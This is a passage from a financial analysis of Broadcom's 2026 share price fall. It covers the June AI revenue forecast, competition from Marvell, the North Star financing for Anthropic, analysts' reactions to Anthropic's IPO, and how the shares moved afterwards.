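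The figure fits that late October price better than it fits much of November. *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Reaches New 52-Week Low* (Jones, 2026) reports that the shares fell as low as $289.77 on 6 November; that price was 41.5% below the high. They recovered to $342.90 at the opening on 20 November, 31% below the high. By 30 November the gap was 37%, according to the headline of *Broadcom-Aktie trotz KI-Boom 37% unter Allzeithoch* (2026).

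A share that falls 33% has to rise about 49% (1 ÷ 0.67 − 1) to regain its original price. Broadcom's shares had to rise 50% from $329.17 to reach $495 again, and 71% from their November low.

| Date | Share price | Below the $495 high | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | $479.23 | 3.2% | Results due after the close |
| 5 June | about $385 | about 22% | Disappointing AI forecast, then a fall in all chip shares |
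| 16 July | $376.10 | 24.0% | Down 4.6% that day |
| 20 August | $364.03 | 26.5% | Marvell's deal with Google, announced the day before |
| 14 September | $344.72 | 30.4% | Down 4.8% that day |
| 26 October | $329.17 | 33.5% | North Star financing and Anthropic's prospectus announced |
| 6 November | $289.77 (low) | 41.5% | Lowest price in a year |

Shareholders who had owned Broadcom since New Year lost much less than a third of their money, because the shares had risen sharply before the fall. Barchart reported that they were up 37.7% for the year on 2 June, after jumping as much as 5.2% that afternoon. Investors were buying ahead of the results, and Barchart listed Anthropic's confidential IPO filing of the day before among the reasons, along with Alphabet's plan to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. By 23 October the shares were down 7.1% for the year, according to Griffin (2026),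 in *Why Is Broadcom Inc. (NASDAQ: AVGO) Stock Down 7% This Year?*.

### The June results

Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $10.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 3 May, up 143% from a year earlier and 29% from the previous quarter. The company forecast $16.0 billion for the next quarter, an increase of 48%. That was 7% below the roughly $17.2 billion that analysts had expected, according to Tech Times' *Broadcom Pivots to Chips Only* (2026). Tan also kept the 2027 target for AI revenue at "more than $100 billion", although investors had grown used to him raising it.

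Investors had reason to expect more, because several banks had raised their price targets in mid-May. Barchart noted that Wells Fargo had raised its target from $430 to $545 after concluding that AI chip revenue could be running 30% to 40% above earlier expectations.

Tan announced on the same call that Broadcom would sell some customers only chips, instead of the complete racks it had planned. This could explain part of the gap between the forecast and what analysts expected. If it does, some of the disappointment was over sales that would have added little profit, because racks have low margins and selling fewer of them reduces revenue much more than profit.

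Moadel (2026) reported in *Broadcom Sinks 14% on Soft AI Chip Outlook Despite Earnings Beat* that the shares were down 14% the next morning, at around $410, and that AMD was down 4%. Broadcom closed about 13% lower that day, Thursday 4 June, and fell another 7.9% on Friday. Reuters put the two-day loss at almost 20%.

Reuters' *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026) reports that the PHLX index of chip shares fell 10.3% on the Friday and 12% over both sessions, so it must have lost only about 2% on the Thursday. Broadcom is in the index and its own fall must account for some of that 2%, so Thursday's loss was almost entirely Broadcom's.

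On Friday Broadcom did better than most of its peers. Marvell fell 16.7%, Micron 13.3% and AMD 10.9%, while Nvidia lost 6.2%, according to Pedone and Nguyen's *Marvell, Micron shares tumble as the chip sector suffers its worst day*. Axios' *Chips sector bloodbath drags Nasdaq down 4.2%* (2026) attributes the falls to a strong jobs report, which pushed up bond yields and made it more expensive for AI companies to keep spending. Ohsung Kwon, chief equity strategist at Wells Fargo, told Reuters that the sector had been "way overbought".

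| | 4 June | 5 June | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about −13% | −7.9% | almost −20% |
| PHLX chip index | about −2% | −10.3% | −12% |

Broadcom lost about $94 a share over the two days. It would have lost about $58 if it had only matched the index, so about $36 of the fall was particular to the company. That is probably an underestimate because, according to Reuters, Broadcom's weak report helped set off the selling elsewhere.

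Broadcom's shares fell by just over 13% for the week, Axios reported, so they must have gained roughly 8% between Monday and Wednesday. Part of the two-day loss therefore reversed that gain.

### Falling behind other chip makers in the summer

The shares closed at $394.28 on 15 July, slightly above their 5 June level. They fell 4.6% the next day, and Weiss Ratings treated the drop as a continuation of the decline that followed the June results.

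Sirois (2026), in *Broadcom Has Taken a Haircut Over 3 Months*, wrote in mid-August that Broadcom had slipped while the rest of the AI chip companies surged. AMD had mostly recovered by 17 August, trading at about $514, roughly 5% below its price before Broadcom's June report, while Broadcom was still about 21% below its own. The general sell-off of 5 June therefore can't explain why Broadcom's shares were still so far down ten weeks later.

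Competition is a better explanation. Broadcom was down 4.1% by early afternoon on 19 August, the day Google announced its deal with Marvell, and StockStory attributed the fall to worries about Broadcom's future share of Google's business. Investors respond to news like this by moving money from one chip maker to another, so an index of the whole industry barely changes. But the drop was not unusual for Broadcom, whose shares had moved by more than 5% on 19 days in the previous year.

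Anthropic's reported talks with Samsung about a chip of its own raised a similar concern about a different customer.

### The September results and the November low

Broadcom (2026) reported AI revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August. This was 221% more than a year earlier and $0.7 billion above the company's June forecast, but short of the $17.2 billion analysts had hoped for before that forecast. It predicted $21.7 billion for the next quarter. It also gave the outlook for the following two years that investors had wanted but not received in June, with $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027.

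The shares hardly responded to the good quarter and higher forecast, and recovered none of their losses since June. They closed at $361.99 on Friday 11 September, more than a week after the results, compared with $364.03 on 20 August.

The shares may have fallen partly because some investors still wanted more. If Wells Fargo's 30% to 40% applied to Tan's earlier target of $100 billion, the optimists were looking for $130 billion to $140 billion in 2027. Tan replied on the call that if Broadcom could secure more supply, "we will uplift" the forecast (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Falling gross margins were another reason for caution.

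Broadcom's shares fell 4.8% to $344.72 on Monday 14 September, with trading volume 25% above average, according to *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Down 4.8%* (Ryder, 2026). It isn't clear why the shares fell.

By 23 October Broadcom's shares had fallen to about $323. Griffin attributed the fall to doubts about whether a company with such concentrated AI sales could keep beating very high expectations, rather than to weak demand. There were also questions about Broadcom's software accounting. In the same weeks, lenders were growing wary of AI debt, and Broadcom needed them for North Star.

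The larger fall came after the North Star announcement on 26 October. By 5 November, eight trading days later, the shares had lost another 11% and closed at $291.53. Investors had just learned how much of Anthropic's debt Broadcom would guarantee, which could explain the fall, but the timing is the only evidence for this. Anthropic published its prospectus the same day as the announcement, disclosing losses and enormous commitments, and doubts about AI spending in general were spreading. On 13 November, IT-Times' *Broadcom im Fokus* (2026) reported that a well-known analyst had sharply cut the price target for Broadcom and that Wall Street investors were cautious because of skepticism about AI.

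Most of the wider November slump came after Broadcom's shares had passed their low. Schwab's *November Nightmare on Wall Street* counted seven straight losing days for the S&P 500 from 12 November, ending in a rout led by chip and AI infrastructure shares on the 20th. Broadcom's shares gained almost 18% between the close on 5 November and the opening on 20 November, even though the S&P 500 had fallen on each of the last six trading days. By midday on the 20th, Broadcom was down 10.5% from the open, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom (AVGO) Drops 10.5% Intraday, Dragging Key Partners Lower* (2026), but Singh put Nvidia's loss that day at about 14%.

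The general slump therefore helps explain why the shares ended the month 37% below their high, but it did not contribute to the 33% fall, which was complete by 26 October.

### How profits rose while the price fell

A share price equals earnings per share times a multiple, which is the number of dollars investors pay for each dollar of annual earnings. Investors pay a high multiple when they expect earnings to grow fast. If they become less sure of that growth, the multiple can fall faster than earnings rise.

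Broadcom's adjusted earnings were $2.44 a share in the quarter reported in June and $3.32 in the one reported in September. Its forecast for the following quarter implies about $3.80. (Revenue of $34.8 billion at a 66% operating margin gives an operating profit of $23.0 billion. Interest and tax at the previous quarter's rates leave $18.8 billion, for about 4.94 billion shares.)

The table annualizes each quarter by multiplying it by four. For the earnings investors expected in June, it uses the $3.32 that Broadcom later reported. This is a fair substitute because AI revenue for the quarter was between the company's forecast and analysts' earlier expectations.

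| | 3 June | 26 October | 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing price | $479.23 | $329.17 | $291.53 |
| Latest reported earnings per share, annualized | $9.76 | $13.28 | $13.28 |
| Multiple of reported earnings | 49 | 25 | 22 |
| Next quarter's expected earnings, annualized | $13.28 | $15.20 | $15.20 |
| Multiple of expected earnings | 36 | 22 | 19 |

Between 3 June and 26 October, Broadcom's expected earnings rose by about 14%, but the ratio of its share price to those earnings fell by 40%. Together, these changes account for the 31% drop in the share price (1.14 × 0.60 is about 0.69). At June's ratio of 36, the shares would have been worth almost $550 in October.

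Adjusted earnings leave out some real costs, including about $2 billion a quarter in stock-based pay. The pattern is the same under standard accounting rules. Broadcom's earnings rose from $1.91 to $2.68 a share, while its share price fell from 63 to 31 times earnings.

The June price made sense only if earnings kept growing very quickly. Suppose investors will pay 16 times the annual earnings per share they expect two years from now. If they expect $30, they will pay $480 a share. If they lower their forecast to $20, they will pay $320, a third less, even though $20 is still 50% more than Broadcom's annualized earnings of $13.28 a share in the summer.

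Broadcom did not lower its forecasts, so investors must have trusted them less, disliked what it would take to meet them, or required a higher return for waiting. Interest rates can explain a higher required return, but probably not much of the fall. A dollar of profit due in ten years is worth about 46 cents today if investors require an annual return of 8%, and about 42 cents if they require 9%, so a rise of one percentage point lowers its value by only 9%.

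### How much of the fall came from Anthropic

A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic accounts for between a tenth and a third of the fall up to 26 October. The shares lost about $150 between the close on 3 June and that date. Around $58 of this matches the chip index's fall on 4 and 5 June. Broadcom's shares lost another $36 on those two days, after a disappointing forecast that covered all its AI customers and its networking equipment. If Anthropic's part of that $36 matched its share of AI revenue, which Mizuho estimates at a little over a third, it comes to $13.

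Broadcom's shares lost the remaining $56 or so between 5 June and 26 October. They lost about $16 of that on the day of the Marvell deal, which concerned Google. Nobody can say how to divide the other $40 between Anthropic, lower margins, Broadcom's software business and everything else. Anthropic therefore accounts for between $13 (9%) of the whole fall, if none of that $40 was due to it, and $53 (35%), if all of it was.

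Fear that Anthropic would default can't have been the main cause. The fall took about $740 billion off Broadcom's market value, while the guarantees and the loan together could cost it almost $115 billion at most. Investors also learned the full size of that exposure only in late October. The 11% fall over the next eight trading days, which comes on top of the 33%, is the part of the decline that best fits a worry about Anthropic's debts.

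Losing Anthropic's orders would hurt Broadcom much more than a default on the existing leases. Anthropic should supply between a quarter and a third of Broadcom's revenue in fiscal 2027, so if investors had written off those sales completely, the shares could have fallen by nearly as much as they did. But investors do not seem to have written them off. In September, Tan forecast that Anthropic would become more important to Broadcom, and the shares barely moved in the following days, although anyone who had given up on Anthropic would have had little reason to keep them.

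The estimate leaves out an indirect effect. When all AI shares fall because investors doubt that the spending will pay off, they are partly doubting whether companies like Anthropic can earn enough to pay for their chips. That doubt caused some of the $58 that Broadcom lost along with the index, although Nvidia, AMD and Micron shareholders were exposed to it too.

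## What the analysts argued, and how Broadcom's shares moved afterwards

Of the analysts whose views the press reported in the days after Anthropic published its prospectus, only Luria of D.A. Davidson upgraded Broadcom because of the listing. The others based their views on Anthropic's orders, the North Star financing or the low share price, and would probably have liked the shares even without an IPO.

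### What each analyst claimed

Luria reasoned that the listing would give Anthropic cash, and that OpenAI would follow and could raise even more. Both could then pay for the chips in Broadcom's forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028. He argued that Broadcom's share price did not reflect this. MarketWatch reported that the stock traded at 16 times estimated 2027 earnings. To Luria, this looked as if investors put the chances of both IPOs "near zero". He thought doubts about the two companies' finances partly explained why Broadcom was down 2% for the year while the PHLX chip index was up 60%.

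William Kerwin of the research firm Morningstar was more optimistic but gave the listing less weight. In *Broadcom*, Kerwin (2026) kept his fair value estimate at $650 a share, almost double the market price. (A fair value is what an analyst thinks a share is worth, whereas a price target is usually a forecast for a year ahead.) He cited Anthropic's prospectus as evidence of fast growth and improving profits, and called Anthropic's growth central to his case for Broadcom, but his argument did not involve the cash from the IPO.

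Two other analysts wrote mainly about North Star. Sebastien Naji of William Blair estimated that Broadcom's exposure would peak at $43 billion in the first year and then decline. He added that Broadcom's forecast already included these deliveries, so the deal made the expected sales safer but didn't increase them. William Stein of Truist thought the exposure carried "some, but minimal risk".

The idea that Broadcom would gain from Anthropic's growth predates the prospectus. Insider Monkey's *Broadcom (AVGO) Faces Google Chip Risks* reports that in September the bank Macquarie saw a $40 billion opportunity in Anthropic, along with risks to Broadcom's work for Google.

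| Analyst | Date | Rating and value | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luria, D.A. Davidson | 27 October | Buy, $400 (was $350) | IPO cash makes the forecasts achievable |
| Kerwin, Morningstar | 27 October | Fair value $650, unchanged | Anthropic's orders and growth |
| Naji, William Blair | 27 October | Not reported | North Star pays for sales already forecast |
| Stein, Truist | 27 October | Not reported | The guarantee is unlikely to cost much |
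| Harrison, Rothschild & Co Redburn | 16 November | Neutral, $398 (was $595) | Valuation |

Investment columnists repeated parts of these arguments. Sirois (2026), in *Broadcom's $63B Anthropic Deal Could Be The One*, thought North Star resolved the biggest doubt, whether a fast-growing AI company could pay for so much capacity. Luke Lango of InvestorPlace, whose view was closer to Luria's, argued in *Anthropic IPO* (2026), just before trading began, that a stronger balance sheet would make suppliers more confident of being paid. But he wanted to see other AI companies raise money before concluding that financing had become easier.

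The German article *Broadcom wird größter Profiteur des Anthropic-IPOs* cited unnamed analysts who saw enormous potential in Broadcom's shares. It appeared the day after Luria's upgrade, its most likely source. But Luria had not singled out Broadcom as the biggest beneficiary, and he expected Nvidia and Micron to recover as well.

### What the $400 target assumes

A price of $329.17 at 16 times 2027 earnings implies estimated earnings of about $20.60 a share. A price of $400 is 19.4 times that figure. If Luria used the same estimate, his entire 21.5% gain comes from investors paying a higher multiple.

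| Earnings per share in 2027 | Share price at 16 times | Share price at 19.4 times |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $240 | $291 |
| $18 | $288 | $349 |
| $20.60 | $330 | $400 |
| $25 | $400 | $485 |

The $18 row shows roughly what Broadcom would earn per share in fiscal 2027 if it only met its own forecast. Total revenue of about $167 billion at a 66% operating margin gives $110 billion of operating profit. After interest and tax at the summer's rates, about $90 billion is left for 4.94 billion shares. Analysts estimating $20.60 may expect Broadcom to beat its forecast, or they may be using the calendar year, which includes two months of the much larger fiscal 2028. At $18, even Luria's higher multiple gives a price of only about $350, his old target.

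Luria's claim that the price left almost no room for successful IPOs is also too strong. Anthropic should supply between a quarter and a third of Broadcom's revenue in fiscal 2027. If losing that revenue cut earnings by the same proportion, they would be about $14 to $15 a share, which at 19.4 times earnings would value the shares at $267 to $300. Investors were paying $329, so by Luria's own measure they already expected some of Anthropic's business to come through. Losing OpenAI's orders too would lower the value further, making his claim even harder to support.

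Luria's target was cautious by Wall Street's standards. Sirois counted 50 analysts covering Broadcom, of whom 47 recommended buying the shares and three recommended holding them. Their average target was $530, or almost 26 times the same 2027 earnings. The shares had fallen by about a third while nearly all of these analysts recommended them, so another "buy" rating is weak evidence that the shares will rise.

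### Kerwin's $60 billion of revenue

A price of $650 would be about 32 times 2027 earnings and 35% above Broadcom's highest close until then. But Kerwin thought the shares would prove extremely cheap if growth continued after 2028. Morningstar rated the uncertainty of its estimate "high".

Kerwin also expected North Star alone to bring Broadcom nearly $60 billion of revenue in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Naji's statement that the deal covered about half of Anthropic's needs that year. If both were right, Anthropic's full needs would bring Broadcom almost $120 billion, more than Broadcom forecast from all its AI customers. Kerwin did think Broadcom would beat its forecast, but he may have counted nearly the whole cost of the systems as Broadcom's revenue. At Rasgon's $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, North Star's 1.5 gigawatts would bring Broadcom only about $18 billion.

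Naji's "half" is uncertain too, since 1.5 gigawatts is less than a third of the 5 that Tan expects Anthropic to deploy in 2027.

Kerwin and MarketWatch put Anthropic's commitments to Broadcom at about $161 billion. Other accounts of the prospectus give $125.2 billion. The $36 billion difference is close to the size of the Big Sky deal, so the larger figure may include leases that the smaller one leaves out.

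### The case against Broadcom

Sirois was broadly favorable but also set out much of the opposing case. Broadcom's whole fiscal 2027 AI forecast depends on six customers for custom accelerators, and two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, needed financing vehicles to buy chips. If Anthropic becomes the largest customer, as Tan expects, a listing that strengthens Anthropic also makes Broadcom more dependent on it.

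The guarantees add to that dependence. Thuener had said Broadcom "may provide modest residual value guarantees", and Sirois noted that management had set no cap on them. Their $43 billion peak is large in dollars, but it equals about $8.70 per Broadcom share, or less than 3% of the price on the day of the announcement. Even a total loss on North Star would hurt shareholders less than losing Anthropic's future orders.

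Stein considered such a loss remarkably unlikely because many AI developers use TPUs. Kerwin likewise thought Broadcom would have to pay only if Anthropic defaulted and demand for AI collapsed so far that lenders could not find another use for the chips. Both are right that a default alone would not be enough, but the same slump in demand could make Anthropic default and leave the chips without another user. Few TPU users could take over a gigawatt of equipment.

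Broadcom's shares fell 4% on 16 October as investors considered Tan's own warning about the shortage of capital, according to Moadel (2026), in *Broadcom Falls 4% as CEO Hock Tan's Capital Warning Hangs Over AI*. Shares in makers of custom chips fell much more than those in the wider chip industry that day. This partly supports Luria, because if a shortage of money was holding the shares down, a huge amount of new money should help. But Anthropic's cash doesn't help Broadcom's other customers.

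Lower margins are a separate problem, and more orders from Anthropic can make it worse. The shares fell 11% the day after Tan named Anthropic as a customer in December 2025. Coleman (2026), in *Broadcom Stock*, linked the fall to a forecast given on the same occasion that gross margin would drop by about one percentage point. A month later the shares were down 13%. Investors had cared more about how little profit some of the sales would bring than about the good news about Anthropic.

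Mike Harrison of Rothschild & Co Redburn made the most prominent negative call on 16 November, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading. International Business Times' *Broadcom Drops for Second Day* (2026) reported that he cut Broadcom to neutral and lowered his target by a third, to $398. "Guidance implies Broadcom trades at 11x FY28 EPS," he wrote, or 11 times fiscal 2028 earnings per share. At the previous close of about $347, that implies earnings of roughly $31.50 a share.

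Eleven times earnings is cheap for a company growing this fast, so the remark alone is an odd reason for a downgrade. The multiple may be low because investors don't believe the 2028 forecast or expect growth to stop soon afterwards. The research firm SemiAnalysis had cut its own forecasts for spending on AI accelerators, citing weaker demand, tighter financing and regulatory scrutiny.

Harrison rated Broadcom neutral and Luria rated it a buy, but Harrison's price target was only $2 lower, so they disagreed much less about the company's value than their different ratings imply. Luria had started from a lower share price and was raising an unusually cautious target, while Harrison was giving up an optimistic one.

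Investors might also have anticipated the good news. They had known since June that Anthropic was preparing to list, and Naji pointed out that Broadcom's forecast already included the North Star chips. Broadcom's shares rose 4% on the day of Luria's upgrade, adding about $65 billion to its market value, but they soon lost that gain. *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Up 3.1%* (Byerly, 2026) gives a close of $322.23 for 2 November, below the price before the upgrade, so little of that first reaction can have been left in the price by the time of the IPO.

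### Other companies named as winners

Luria thought Broadcom, Nvidia and Micron were all priced as if the AI boom had ended. Lango said the planned sales of Broadcom, AMD and Alphabet (Google's parent) depended on Anthropic's financing. Naji upgraded AMD on 16 November because of its server processors, not because of Anthropic.

Some of these companies own much larger stakes in Anthropic than Broadcom. In the private sale, Google and Nvidia each bought ten times as many Anthropic shares as Broadcom. A $10 rise in Anthropic's share price therefore adds about $1.2 billion to the value of each of those purchases and $120 million to the value of Broadcom's. Google and Amazon had also invested earlier.

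As a supplier, Broadcom earns more when Anthropic spends more on chips. Rasgon estimates that one more gigawatt of orders brings Broadcom $11 billion to $12 billion of revenue. That is about a hundred times what Broadcom gains from a $10 rise in Anthropic's shares. Anthropic's profits might grow because it finds a way to serve its customers with fewer chips, which would be good for its shareholders but bad for Broadcom.

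Alphabet and Amazon have some protection because they own part of Anthropic as well as supplying it. If Anthropic moved work from Broadcom's racks to Amazon's Trainium chips, Amazon would gain a sale and keep its stake. Alphabet would still own its Anthropic shares if Anthropic used fewer TPUs. But Anthropic is a smaller part of their businesses than of Broadcom's, so its success would change their share prices less.

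### Conflicts of interest

Bank of America has the clearest conflict of interest among the firms that publish research on Broadcom. Arya, who questioned Tan about data centers in September, covers Broadcom for the bank, and the bank is arranging North Star's senior debt with Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. The three banks plan to sell about half of that debt to investors, who will pay more for it if they think well of Broadcom. Morgan Stanley also leads the group of banks providing Anthropic's $15 billion credit line.

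The underwriters listed on the cover of Anthropic's final prospectus shared hundreds of millions of dollars in fees. US rules require banks to keep their analysts apart from the staff who win underwriting business, and to disclose conflicts in research notes. Underwriters' analysts must also wait at least ten days after an IPO before publishing on the newly listed company. The wait does not apply to research on the company's suppliers, so an underwriter could publish a favorable note on Broadcom while selling Anthropic's shares.

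D.A. Davidson, Morningstar, William Blair, Truist and Redburn were not among the four lenders that announced North Star, so Luria's call can't be dismissed as a sales pitch for the chip financing. Morningstar stated that Kerwin owned no shares in the companies he discussed.

Columnists have different incentives, because their publishers sell newsletters or collect readers' addresses. Sirois's favorable article carried an advertisement for a list of the ten best stocks to buy, for which Broadcom "didn't make the cut". Companies that sell Broadcom's products had an interest too. Haranas (2026), in *VMware Partner*, quoted an enthusiastic executive at 11:11 Systems, a partner of Broadcom's VMware business. 11:11 Systems benefits from closer ties between Broadcom and Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos model had helped Broadcom make its VMware software more secure.

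### The shares after the listing

Broadcom's shares held up fairly well around the listing. They traded at $333.74 on the morning of 16 November and opened at $342.90 on the 20th, the morning after Anthropic's debut, although US indexes had fallen to seven-month lows in between. Within three hours of that opening, they had dropped to $306.97. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research called the debut a critical step in reassuring investors about AI but "really just the beginning", Stan reported.

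| Date | Broadcom's share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October, close | $329.17 | Prospectus and North Star announced |
| 5 November, close | $291.53 | Lowest close in the period |
| 13 November, close | about $347 | Last close before Harrison's downgrade |
| 20 November, open | $342.90 | Morning after Anthropic's first day |
| 20 November, midday | $306.97 | Sell-off in AI shares |
| 30 November, close | $327.08 | Up 2.3% that day |
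| 3 December, close | about $344 | Chip index above 10,000 |
| 4 December, close | $317.18 | Down 7.8% that day |

Broadcom closed at $327.08 on 30 November (EconoTimes, *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results*, 2026), 32% below its record close of 2 June. (A German headline that day said 37%, which may have been based on an older price or one in euros.) By then Goldman Sachs had cut its target from $540 to $460 and UBS from $470 to $425, so the listing had not led either bank to value Broadcom more highly, though both still recommended buying the shares.

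On 4 December Broadcom's shares fell further than the PHLX chip index (ticker SOX), which lost 6.4%, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*. *Broadcom muss es mit den Zahlen richten* (2026), a German article published two days later, described investors fleeing AI shares and hoping that strong results from Broadcom would calm them.

Broadcom compares better with the index over a longer period. The index began 2026 at about 7,100, so its 60% gain had taken it to roughly 11,300 when Luria published his upgrade. After the drop on 4 December it stood near 9,400, about 17% lower. Broadcom's shares fell about 7% from their close on the day of the upgrade. The gap Luria had pointed out between Broadcom and other chip shares narrowed, but mainly because the others fell.

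### Why these prices can't settle the claim

The change in Broadcom's share price depends heavily on the starting point. On 4 December the shares were 7.5% below 20 November's opening price, 3% above 20 November's midday price, and almost 9% above the close on 5 November.

The shares are also too volatile for a modest benefit to show up quickly. They moved by more than 5% on 19 days in the year to August, which suggests a typical daily move of about 3%. Over the ten trading days after Anthropic's debut, random moves of that size would commonly add up to 9% in either direction. Luria forecast a gain of 21.5%, which would amount to less than 1% over those ten days if it were spread evenly over a year.

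When Anthropic listed, only the part investors hadn't expected should have moved Broadcom's share price. Anthropic kept about $117 billion, $32 billion more than its earlier estimate. If it spent 14% to 28% of the extra money on leasing Broadcom's chips, in line with Broadcom's share of its commitments, that would be $4.5 billion to $9 billion. Even if all of that became profit, it would equal about half a percent or less of Broadcom's $1.6 trillion market value. A lower risk of default would add something, but probably too little to notice.

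Other news was also affecting the shares. International Business Times reported that some investors had bought Broadcom in the week before the listing because they thought a leadership crisis at Nvidia would send customers to its competitors. They then sold AI chip shares in general, including Broadcom's.

Half of Luria's condition also remains unmet, since OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027.

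Broadcom is due to report its first results since the listing on 9 December. The quarter ended before Anthropic received the IPO money, so the figures can't show its effect either. Broadcom's outlook for fiscal 2027 could show it, if Tan raises the outlook and attributes the increase to firmer orders from Anthropic.
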